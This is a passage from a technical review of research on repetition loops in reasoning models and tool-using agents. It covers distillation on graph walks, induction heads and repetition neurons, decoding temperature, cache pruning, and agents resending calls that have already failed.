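A model can also loop when it has no hard step to learn. Pipis and colleagues showed this with a different set of walks on the five-armed graph. Each time a training walk reached the root, it chose an arm at random. If the arm ended in the wrong place, the walk returned to the root and chose again. A model that learned these walks perfectly would give each arm a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, with an average probability of about 0.21 for the arm it visited most.

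However, the same arm tended to come out slightly ahead on every visit. Across successive visits to the root, the model's top choice stayed the same 80.46% of the time and its second choice 60.29%. (The uncorrected version of the paper gave 96.7% and 76.7%.) If the errors were independent across visits, each figure would be about 20%. Pipis and colleagues call errors that persist between visits temporally correlated errors.

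Under greedy decoding, a lead of one percentage point is enough to make the model choose the same dead end every time. It reached the goal in 44.43% of graphs, about what one would expect if it tried two of the five arms, on average, before looping. Sampling almost completely fixes the problem in this case, raising the success rate to about 99%, because the difference between probabilities of 0.21 and 0.20 hardly matters when the model draws at random.

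Changing the training data also prevented repetition. In a variant, the probability of entering each visited arm fell by 0.1, and the unvisited arms shared the difference. After one failed arm, its probability was 0.1 and that of each of the other four was 0.225. A model trained on these walks never entered the same arm twice under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. The preference for new arms in the training data only had to be larger than the model's small errors in favour of old ones. The result suggests that training on reasoning that moves away from failed approaches might reduce loops in real models, but Pipis and colleagues did not test this outside the graphs.

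### The divisibility loop

Problem I-5 of AIME 2025 is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly worked out that the four digits in odd positions must add up to 18, and so must the four in even positions. It then set aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which is not allowed. The model reached this contradiction about five more times by the same reasoning.

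This looks like a walk that keeps returning to the root and entering the same wrong arm. In all five greedy continuations from the first contradiction, the teacher corrected the mistake at once, while the student repeated it two or three more times before correcting it. At temperature 0.7, the teacher escaped the contradiction in all 50 samples and the student in 19. At temperature 1, the teacher escaped in 48 and the student in 21.

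Correlated errors are only a partial match for this loop. In the random-arm experiment, all the choices were equally good and the student's probabilities were nearly right. In this loop, one choice was clearly better, and the student gave it much less probability than the teacher did. Pipis and colleagues therefore compare the loop to a different experiment, which combines a hard step with correlated errors.

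In that experiment, the graph has ten arms. The training walk takes the correct arm with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong arms with probability 0.125. At first, the student can't tell which arm is correct. Once it has tried a wrong arm and come back, it can easily identify that arm from its record of the walk. The best probability it can learn for returning to this arm is 0.125, the arm's frequency in the training data. The student still can't tell the other nine arms apart, so they split the remaining 0.875 equally, at about 0.097 each. This makes the arm that just failed the most probable single choice.

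The trained model's behavior fit this explanation. Its top choice stayed the same between successive visits to the root 94.58% of the time. Under greedy decoding, it entered its most-visited arm an average of 16.89 times. It reached the goal in 15.0% of graphs under greedy decoding, compared with 79.8% at temperature 1. The teacher had strongly preferred the correct arm, but each wrong arm the student tried became easier to single out than the right one.

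Returning to a mistake is common in small reasoning models when they fail. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, looked at incorrect attempts on AIME 2025 by three of DeepSeek's Qwen students. They counted how many of these attempts repeatedly resumed from a step that the model had already rejected:

| Model size | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|
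| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion parameters | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion parameters | 44% | 28% |

Nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, reduced these returns but fell far short of eliminating them. The figures cover only failed attempts, so they do not show how often a model goes back to a rejected step and still succeeds. They also do not distinguish a persistent small error from a hard step.

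### Signs of uncertainty before a loop

Under both explanations, a model should be less certain just before a loop begins. Under the proposition, a teacher choosing between two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 has an entropy of 0.61. A student that has spread the 0.7 evenly over five steps has an entropy of 1.74, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six options.

Duan and colleagues found indirect evidence of this in real models. They compared 50 responses that fell into sentence loops with 50 that did not, and counted words such as "But" and "Wait", where a model's entropy is often high. These words were most frequent just before the visible repetition started, and the model also gave them more weight when computing the next token. Duan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has reached an impasse.

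However, counting such words does not measure entropy at the decision that started the loop. These words also introduce new attempts, so a passage full of them may already be a semantic loop. To test the explanations more directly, researchers would need to find the first unnecessary return to an old step and examine the probabilities the model assigned to the alternatives at that point.

Whatever starts a sentence loop often acts long before a repetition counter could detect it. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these loops from the model's internal activity. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, it detected 74% of them, an average of 44 sentences in advance, but it also gave a false alarm on 24% of the responses that didn't loop.

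### From small graphs to large models

The graph experiments show that imperfect learning is enough to cause loops, even when the training data strongly favours progress. They do not show how many loops in real models start this way. The difficulty of choosing an arm is also unusual, because a Transformer can represent a simple solution, which is to trace the path back from the goal. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the failure comes from training the model to predict one token at a time, and a Transformer can learn the solution if it trains on several tokens at once.

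Other changes to training also help. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports perfect accuracy on a star graph with five arms for a model that also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. Standard training failed on the same graph, as did two methods that predict several tokens ahead. Frydenlund got ordinary next-token training to work on small graphs by hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes, which blocks the one-connection shortcut, but success declined as the graphs grew. He argues that the task is hard because it consists of a single decision that the model cannot learn in smaller parts. Many real proofs contain intermediate steps that a model can practise separately, so a language model may find a mathematical step hard for different reasons, such as limited capacity or too few similar examples. This difference is less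 of a problem for the theory because the experiments with one- and two-layer models produced loops from limited capacity alone.

The argument is even harder to extend to leading models, because reinforcement learning plays a large part in their training. Pipis and colleagues argue that this training resembles distillation from a better version of the same model, since it samples several attempts and reinforces the correct ones. The model still has to learn from text better than its typical output, so some steps may remain too hard for it. They have little direct evidence for this. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models looped at about the same rate, though one had received a small amount of extra reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also discourages loops, because a response that repeats itself until it runs out of space usually earns no reward, and the graph experiments leave out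 this effect.

The comparison between students and teachers has a similar gap. QwQ-32B is about 20 times larger than OpenThinker3-1.5B and learned in a different way, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of hard steps. Pipis and colleagues suggest finding the points in a teacher's text that a student learns badly and adding short hints there. Training students of one size on the same text, with and without the hints, would test their explanation much more directly. If the hints reduced loops under greedy decoding more than the same amount of extra text elsewhere did, that would be strong evidence that hard steps cause loops in real models.

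The divisibility problem also includes a loop that the student's learning errors cannot fully explain. After leaving its first loop, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a new mistake and began looking for sets of three digits that add up to 17. With 2 as the last digit, the other three even-position digits should add up to 16. The model found all three sets that add up to 17, then listed the same candidates again without end. When the teacher continued from this point under greedy decoding, it looped too, in all five continuations, although it had reached the correct answer every time from the earlier contradiction. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's 50 samples made progress, compared with 10 of the student's. Progress here meant counting the sets correctly, so a continuation that escaped the loop could still be heading for a wrong answer.

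## Why is a loop hard to leave once it has begun?

A model may first repeat a step because the next one is hard, or because of a small, persistent error in its probabilities. The repeated text then becomes part of the context and makes another repeat more likely, an effect researchers call self-reinforcement. Measuring this effect requires access to a model's probabilities and internal activity, so the evidence comes from open models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

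### Each repeat makes the next more probable

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that when a phrase appeared several times in a row, GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, gave it a higher probability with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, regardless of length, including randomly sampled ones.

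The result is puzzling because people rarely write this way. In Wikitext-103, a large collection of Wikipedia text, consecutive sentence repeats occur at a rate of about 0.02%. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on that collection and then gave it sentences repeated up to 100 times. They compared each token's probability in a repeat with its probability in the first copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love".

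A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. The average probability then climbed with each further copy until it levelled off. The same happened with sentences from books, sentences from Wikipedia and strings of random words. The probability climbed faster for sentences that were more probable to begin with, which are the kind greedy decoding produces.

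Xu and colleagues also weakened the effect by training the model further on repeated sentences, with a penalty that pushed each token's probability towards a fixed fraction of its value in the previous copy. With a fraction of one half, a token with probability 0.8 in one copy would have a target of 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. The model then repeated itself much less and predicted ordinary text as well as before.

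### How a model copies from its context

Transformers have components called attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the calculation for the current one. Each head gives every visible token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the context. Suppose the context ends "So x must be even. So x must", and the model has to choose the next token.

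1. In an earlier layer, one head adds to each token's internal representation a record of the token before it. The representation of "be" now includes the information that "must" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "must", with these records and finds the match at "be".
3. The induction head gives "be" a large weight and raises its score as the next token.

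Once the model has written "be", the same steps make "even" more likely, and so on to the end of the sentence. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones.

Each new copy of a sentence gives the head another place to match. Suppose a context has 500 unrelated tokens, the repeated sentence has 10 tokens, and the head gives a matching position 50 times the weight of a non-matching one. With one earlier copy, the match receives 9% of the head's attention. With 5 copies, the matches receive 31% in total, and with 20 copies, 60%. The share stays below 85% because each copy also adds nine tokens that do not match. Attention is not the same as token probability, but this simple model has the same rise and ceiling that Xu and colleagues measured.

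Models need this ability for ordinary work, such as reusing a variable name or following a pattern set by examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced their ability to learn from the context, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) later reported the effects of removing the 1% and 3% of heads that matched earlier text most strongly in larger models. It concludes that these heads are essential for learning from examples, and that the matching can be approximate.

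### Neurons that respond to repetition

Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. Between the attention steps, a Transformer has layers of simpler units called neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) compared neuron activity in the 30 tokens before and after repetition began, in 1,000 texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. A small number of neurons became much more active after repetition began, and the most responsive ones grew more active as it continued.

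Hiraoka and Inui then switched these neurons off from the point where the text began to repeat. The number of repetitive texts fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. They also raised the neurons' activity in texts that had not been repeating. In one example, the model finished its current sentence and then began copying sentences it had written before the change. The neurons therefore help cause repetition, but most loops continued without them. Raising the activity of randomly chosen neurons also produced many repetitive texts, so disturbing a model's normal activity can be enough to start a loop.

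Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, tested how Llama-3.1-8B changes when components that copy text are removed. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetitive text, and removing repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced it by up to 40%. But the model also lost much of its ability to learn from examples. In one task, it had to learn from ten labelled strings that strings like XHXH belong to one class and strings like ZEWF to another. Across five such tasks, the share of patterned items the model recognised fell by 53 to 77 percentage points without the heads, and by 38 to 68 points without 250 of the late neurons. Removing 250 repetition neurons from the middle layers lowered that share by only 2 to 7 points and still reduced repetition.

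Removing both the heads and the late neurons did more damage than removing either alone. Doan and colleagues take this as a sign that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. The result would be equally likely if the two worked in parallel, so the order remains a hypothesis.

Copying heads may also become active in a loop only after it has started. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, had the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model continue 16,000 sentence openings with greedy decoding, and 82% of the continuations fell into repeated cycles. For comparison, they showed the model each repeated sequence twice in a prompt, which made it copy the same text. Two heads supported the repeated token in both settings. In the spontaneous loops, their support peaked only at the second cycle, when the context already contained matching copies. Many other heads favoured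 the repeated token too. Mahaut and Franzon inferred this from the heads' outputs without switching any heads off, so the results show which heads were active in a loop but not which ones the loop needed.

Blocking exact copying might also turn a verbatim loop into a semantic one. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified other induction heads that copy whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The same could happen in a chain of thought.

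### A few loops in the training data are enough

Pipis and colleagues tested whether a model can learn self-reinforcement from very rare examples. They reused the star-shaped graph with five arms, with walks that sometimes explore a wrong arm. In the new training data, 0.1% of the walks only moved back and forth between the start and the root. The trained model behaved normally at the beginning of a walk, but as it kept returning to the start, the probability of jumping back again rose towards 1. When the training data had no looping walks, this probability stayed roughly constant.

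A short calculation shows why such a small share matters. An ordinary walk moves from the start to the root with probability 0.7 and jumps back with probability 0.3, so it makes the round trip with probability 0.21. A looping walk always makes it. Each round trip therefore multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping one by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. For a learner that matches the training data exactly, the probabilities on arriving at the root would be:

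| Round trips so far | Probability that this is a looping walk | Probability of jumping back again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 42% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 99.7% | 0.998 |

The rising confidence is therefore correct for the training data, where a text that has repeated itself eight times is probably one of the rare texts that keep repeating. But here the model wrote the repeats itself, perhaps only because it could not find the right arm.

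This also helps explain the puzzle about human writing, because repeated sentences can be very rare overall while another repeat is still the best guess after several. Pipis and colleagues suggest that real models learn this from a few highly repetitive documents in their training data, and they saw confidence build up in the same way in real reasoning traces. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and looping. When they blocked some of the attention to repeated words during training, looping fell substantially.

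Pipis and colleagues connect the effect to self-conditioning, Sinha and colleagues' (2026) term for a model making more errors once its own errors are in the context. But self-conditioning does not explain every persistent mistake. In the earlier experiment where the walks chose arms at random, the model's second choice often stayed the same from one visit to the next. Greedy decoding never acts on a second choice, so this preference could not have come from the model making that choice earlier.

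### Inside a reasoning model's loop

Duan and colleagues studied loops in larger reasoning models, mainly a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek and Qwen3-8B. Before the models began repeating sentences word for word, their text already kept returning to the same ideas, often with doubts about the last step or proposals to reread the problem. When the wording began to repeat, the entropy of the next-token distribution dropped towards zero.

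They also compared the model's internal state at the same token in successive cycles, such as the "But" that opened each repeated paragraph. Two measures of the difference between these states shrank almost to nothing as the loop went on. This is not very surprising, because a model that reads nearly the same recent text should compute nearly the same state. It explains why the model makes no hidden progress while it repeats itself.

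Attention in these models has a V shape, with high weights on the first few tokens of the context and on the most recent ones, and low weights in between. This shape is harmless in normal text, but in a loop the recent tokens are all repeats, so the model draws mostly on its own repetition. Duan and colleagues found that the weight on repeated tokens grew as the loop continued, and they argue that this makes the loop nearly inescapable. They did not change the attention weights to see whether the loop would stop, so the V shape could be a cause of the loop's persistence or could only accompany it.

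They intervened only in the text, inserting an instruction such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" after 20 repeats of a block of digits or three repeats of a sentence. Given up to 4,000 more tokens, the models finished their reasoning in 58% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the type of loop. Inserting the instruction earlier, when a detector predicted a sentence loop, raised the completion rate by 2 to 8 percentage points in all eight models tested, or one to four more completions out of 50 loops per model.

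These figures suggest that a loop is easier to leave than "inescapable" implies, at least with outside help. But Duan and colleagues don't report how often the model finishes its reasoning from the same loops without the instruction, and a model that finishes may still answer incorrectly.

### Why temperature works better early

Sampling at a moderate temperature can stop a loop from forming. Xu and colleagues point out that sampled sentences are less probable than greedy ones, so they reinforce themselves less, and that a random draw can lead the text away from the earlier sentence before copies of it build up. The same temperature has much less effect after that.

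Suppose the repeated sentence has 20 tokens and the model copies each one with probability q. It then repeats the whole sentence with probability q²⁰, and the average number of further complete repeats before it leaves the loop is q²⁰/(1 − q²⁰).

| Probability of each copied token at temperature 1 | Further repeats at temperature 1 | Further repeats at temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
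| 0.99 | 4.5 | 105 |
| 0.999 | 49 | About 5,000 |

At temperature 1, a model at the first stage usually leaves the loop before it completes another copy. At the last stage, it writes nearly 1,000 more tokens before leaving, and at temperature 0.6 it would reach most output limits first. In the table, q is fixed, but in a real loop it can keep rising. One different token may not be enough to escape, because all the copies remain in the context and the model can start copying them again.

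Nucleus sampling, a common sampling method, can remove even this small chance. Holtzman and colleagues introduced it to avoid both repetition and nonsense. It keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p = 0.9, a copied token that reaches a probability of 0.9 is the only one left in the set, so the model always picks it, as it would under greedy decoding.

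Duan and colleagues used this threshold in their runs at temperature 1.0. On LoopBench, sentence loops in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 61% of responses at temperature 0.1 to 45% at 0.6 and 4% at 1.0. Numerical loops fell from 31% to 17% and then 15% at the same temperatures. In Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rose from 20% at the lowest temperature to 39% at the highest. The difference between sentence and numerical loops makes sense if temperature mainly acts before a loop forms. A model writing an argument has many chances to change direction before its first exact repeat, while a periodic decimal expansion is repetitive as soon as the model starts writing it correctly. But Duan and colleagues set the temperature at the start of each run, so they did not measure its effect on an established loop, which would have required raising it partway through.

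### Removing the repeats from memory

If repeated text keeps a loop going, hiding that text from the model should stop the loop. *LoopGuard* presents a program that hides it by deleting entries from the key-value cache, which normally stores attention data for each earlier token so that the model does not have to recompute it. Once a token's entry is deleted, later tokens can no longer attend to that token.

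The program monitors the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a run of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, which usually hold the start of the instructions, a sparse sample of older text, and some recent text from outside the repetition.

The tests used Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B with greedy decoding, on prompts designed to cause loops. One set contained requests for lists of names and facts from news articles in a strict data format, and the other contained instructions to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly. The models looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs with the full cache and in 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard. Outputs with LoopGuard ended after about 1,400 tokens on average instead of running to the limit of 2,500.

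Deleting context does more than remove repeats, so the full program needs to be compared with other ways of deleting it. A version that pruned the cache all the time still looped in 79.8% of runs, although it intervened 12.5 times per run, compared with 4.8 for the full program. On the draft-and-correct prompts, H2O, a memory-saving method that keeps the tokens with the most attention, looped in 99.8% to 100% of runs, compared with 93.5% to 94.7% without pruning, as expected if repeated tokens attract attention and then sustain the loop. These comparisons are the most direct evidence that the repeated text in a model's context helps keep it looping, though only for two very small models.

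The models needed nearly five interventions per run, which suggests that they often started looping again after an escape. On an ordinary question-answering test over long documents, LoopGuard did not lower the score, which was 53.6 with it and 50.5 with the full cache. However, its detector can miss semantic loops, because a model that keeps rewording the same idea can produce text varied enough to pass all the checks.

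## Why does a model repeat an action it has just seen fail?

Agents often resend a command right after reading that it failed. This is surprising because an agent gets outside evidence of its mistake, such as a missing-file error or a failed test, while a model working through a chain of thought usually has only its own judgement to rely on.

According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), the harness keeps prompting the model until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns. In one of Gumaan's runs, a model with 0.5 billion parameters converted 88 kilometres to miles and then tried to save the result to a file. The model sent exactly the same faulty call five times, until it ran out of steps. By the last attempt, its context held four copies of the call, each followed by an error message.

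### How a failure record can encourage a repeat

Gumaan measured the effect of such records on six models that were chosen because they fit on a laptop. They have 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and most agents in practical use run on far larger models.

The main experiment used a simulated office with tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Gumaan took a correct call and broke it, for example by changing the tool name *find_contact* to *find_contacts*. The corrective gain, G, compares the model's probability of writing the broken call before and after the failure enters the context:

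G = log p(call | context before the attempt) − log p(call | context with the attempt and its error)

A positive gain means that the record made the call less likely, as the harness's designers intend. The gain was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38, so the record made the call more likely. This average is equivalent to multiplying the probability of each token by about 2.8.

Gumaan compared the probability of the broken call with that of the correct call and two other wrong ones. Among these four, the broken call's average share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding wrote the exact broken call on none of the items before the failure and on 19% of them afterwards.

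| Model | Share before the failure | Share after it | Exact repeats after it, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

The share rose in every model, but nearly all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family. A call can become more likely relative to three alternatives and still be less likely than some other text the model might write.

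### Copying and meaning

To separate the effect of the copied call from that of the error message, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply that only acknowledged the call. The copying term is the change from having no record of the call to having one with the neutral reply. The meaning term is the further change from the neutral reply to the real error. The two terms add up to −G.

The copying term averaged 14.50 of the 17.38, or 83%. One would expect this copying from induction heads. The meaning term was small and also pushed towards repetition, partly because the error message made the context longer.

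In a second experiment, three of the models were asked to repair short Python programs, with errors from the Python interpreter. The meaning term was slightly negative, so the errors made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program. But for SmolLM2-360M, the copy raised the program's log-probability by 71.02, and the error then lowered it by only 0.67.

Copying also raises the probability of the correct call, because most of that call's text is the same as the broken one's. But in the office experiment, the correct call gained only 4.30 on average, less than the broken call gained.

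### Changing what the model sees

If a model repeats a failed call mainly because the call is still in its context, rewording the error message should make little difference. Gumaan tested this on two of the models. Neither a shorter message nor a longer one that named the right argument measurably changed how often the models repeated the call. Quoting the failed call in the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, and recording the same failure two or three times made it much more likely.

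An instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability of the failed call by +0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gumaan relates this to studies in which forbidding a model to mention something makes it more likely to do so. That explanation fits poorly, because the instruction did not quote the failed call. A simpler explanation is that the instruction leaves the failed call in the context.

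Replacing the failed call with a short description that named the tool and the type of error removed 76% of the effect across the six models. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well in the two models where Gumaan tested both. The benefit therefore came from removing the call, although a model may still need the description to work out a better one.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. The fifth and sixth harnesses in the table blocked the decoder from writing any call that had already failed.

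| Harness | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Adds "do not repeat" | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Describes the failure | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Keeps the record, blocks failed calls | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Describes the failure, blocks failed calls | 7% | 4% | 33% |

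Deleting the failed call led to much more repetition than the other options. Deletion restores the context that produced the call, so greedy decoding produces the same call again. Sampling at a higher temperature would give the model some chance of making a different call. With deletion, 80% of failures were repeats, which is close to the maximum because the first failure in a run cannot be a repeat. If a model makes one good call and then sends the same bad one through the sixth step, four of its five failures are repeats.

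With only 24 tasks, the other differences could be due to chance, both the fall from 31% to 16% and the fall to 24% with the "do not repeat" instruction. That instruction raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, but Gumaan does not claim to know why.

None of the methods that reduced copying increased the number of tasks solved. In the unit-conversion run, describing the failure did not even stop the repeats, because the model worked out the same faulty call again from the task. When the decoder blocked that call, the model added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument. The result counted as a new call but kept the original mistake.

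### Two sources of repetition

The deletion result seems to conflict with the first experiment, in which adding a failure record made the failed call more probable. In the free-running agent, keeping the record led to far fewer repeats than deleting it.

The difference is who wrote the failed call. In the first experiment, Gumaan wrote it, and none of the models would have chosen it under greedy decoding, so its probability had plenty of room to rise. In a real run, the model has just chosen the call itself, so the call is already probable, and without a record of it nothing makes the model less likely to choose it again. A model can repeat a failure by copying it from the context or by making the same decision again. A record of the failed call may make copying more likely and still make the model less likely to reach the same decision.

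Copying seems to matter much less in a larger model. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on programming puzzles that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. At 300 points in its runs, they sampled the next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Many of these calls had worked the first time, so the experiment covers needless repeats in general, not only repeats of failed calls.

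They also went back to 150 points where the model had looped and varied what the context contained about the repeated call:

| What the context contains | Chance that the model makes the call |
|---|---|
| Only the history before the call first ran | 73.7% |
| The same, plus a note that the model proposed the call but did not run it | 73.9% |
| The same, plus a note of what the call would return | 29.0% |
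| The full history, including the call and its result | 16.5% |
| The full history without that record | 53.3% |

Mentioning the call had no visible effect on the model's chance of making it, but stating its result cut that chance by more than half. This is nearly the reverse of what Gumaan found in the tiny models. It agrees with Chen, Xu and colleagues, who found that feedback reduces repeated errors in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The comparison is not exact, because a call that starts with a 74% chance has less room to rise than one that starts near zero.

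Qwen3-8B still looped in 29% of its runs with the full history available. Even a 3.3% chance of a repeat at each step would add up to at least one repeat in a third of 12-step runs, and these runs averaged about 12 steps. The record of a call also seems to become less effective at preventing repeats over time. The model repeated a call 4.9% of the time right after making it, compared with 16.5% at the later points where it had looped.

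### Retrying with the failure still in view

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a mathematical model of agents that retry a whole task while the failed attempt stays in the context. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applied this to results that the company Verdent published for its coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The agent fixed 76.1% of the bugs in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance, three attempts would fix 98.6%. Yang's formula matches the real figure if p₁ is 11.3%. If each attempt has eight steps, this means errors become 7.1 times as likely at each step after a failure.

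Yang fitted the formula's two adjustable probabilities to two numbers, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. Differences between bugs could produce the same results even if the context did no harm. For example, the agent might always fix 73% of the bugs and have an 11.3% chance of fixing each of the others on each attempt. It would then fix 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three, even if it started every attempt afresh.

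In Yang's other data, two agents that did start afresh each time still fell 35 and 37 percentage points short of what independent attempts would achieve within five tries. Yang attributes those gaps to some tasks being harder than others, which could also explain Verdent's smaller gap. Running one agent on the same bugs with and without its failed attempts in view would separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of seeing past failures.

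Yang recommends clearing the context before every retry. The formula for clean retries assumes that each one is a new draw with the original chance of success. That is reasonable if the agent samples its actions, but under greedy decoding an agent that restarts from the same context will make the same failed attempt again.

### When false reports help

A failed action often leaves the environment unchanged, so the agent's next observation gives it little reason to act differently. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) found signs of this using a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. The agent has to move one particular part within 20 steps, but some parts lock others in place, and it has to discover how by trying to move them.

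In a simulation, OpenAI's GPT-4o received some false reports about whether a part had moved. It solved the puzzle in 23.3% of trials when all the reports were accurate and in about 66% when 40% of them were false. Its success rate fell again when more were false. Reports that are wrong half the time carry no information, so the model did best with feedback that was not far from random. It was evidently making poor use of the accurate reports.

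False reports were also associated with fewer loops, which Zenkri and Brock defined as a sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were accurate, and the share was lowest at the 40% error rate. A false report may break a loop by giving the model a different context from the one that led to its last choice. However, a trial ends when the model solves the puzzle, so a quick success leaves less time for a loop to appear.

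OpenAI's o1 solved the puzzle with a real robot in 80% of trials, whether it received camera images or an exact description of the parts. It took up to 11 steps to reach that rate with images and 15 with the description, though it misread the images more often than the description. There were only ten trials of each kind, and both models are now old.

### Actions become predictable before a loop

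Agents that work in a command line can show signs of a loop long before they repeat a command. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues calculated the entropy of each action from its token probabilities. In runs that ended in a loop, entropy began to fall below its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition. *TIDE* (2026) similarly associates loops in agents with overconfidence.

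The long decline in entropy suggests that the actions were becoming more alike before they became identical, so the decline could be an early stage of the loop rather than its cause. Intervening when entropy fell gave modest results. Raising the temperature lowered the loop rate of an 8-billion-parameter agent from 26.7% to 22.9%, and that of Qwen3-Coder-30B from 13.7% to 8.2%. Summarising the history instead lowered the rates to 24.5% and 9.6%.

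### Agents built on commercial models

Large commercial models also repeat failed calls, but the rates vary widely between models and harnesses. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions they had to answer by searching databases or Wikipedia. When the models chose one call at a time, Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical call on 29% to 46% of the questions in three of the five datasets. GPT-5-mini did so on 40% of the Wikipedia questions but on at most about 3% of the others. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B stayed below 3% on all five datasets.

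When a weaker search tool made failures more common, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call on 67% of the Wikipedia questions. In one example, it searched for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger, received an error and sent the same search again. In its reasoning before the repeat, it described the initial searches as still under way, as if it had not received the error.

The rate fell from 67% to 14% when the model had to write a complete plan at the start and revise the rest of it after a failure. Otani and colleagues suggest that planning all the steps makes a model less likely to retry one of them automatically. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the planning agent also made fewer separate decisions. The rates may also differ in ordinary use, because their harness did not use the vendors' own tool-calling interfaces.

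Chen, Singh and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one needless repeat in 21% of puzzles when it had its full history and in 34% when the harness summarised older steps. On the puzzles long enough to trigger a summary, the rate rose from 33% to 62%. As with Qwen3-8B, losing the record of earlier steps seems to make repeats more likely. However, the harness began summarising at only 1,400 tokens, far fewer than these models can handle.

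In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models respond to the contents of an agent's record. They paused an agent just after it had changed data in a simulated set of everyday apps. They then edited the record to report success or failure, either kept or undid the data change, and let another model continue.

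In tasks where Claude Sonnet 5 added a row to a database, it added the row again in 51% of runs when the record falsely reported a failure, and in 4% when the record correctly reported success. The original call was in the context in both cases, so copying it cannot explain the difference. According to the false error message, no data had changed, so trying again was sensible. Some repeats after a failure are therefore correct for an agent that relies on error messages.

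Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 also checked the apps for themselves. When the record showed success, they sent the request again in 53% of runs if the change was missing and in 10% if it was there. The older GPT-4o-mini sent it again in more than half of its runs, regardless of what the record showed or whether the change was there.

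## When a line of reasoning stalls, does the model try a different one?

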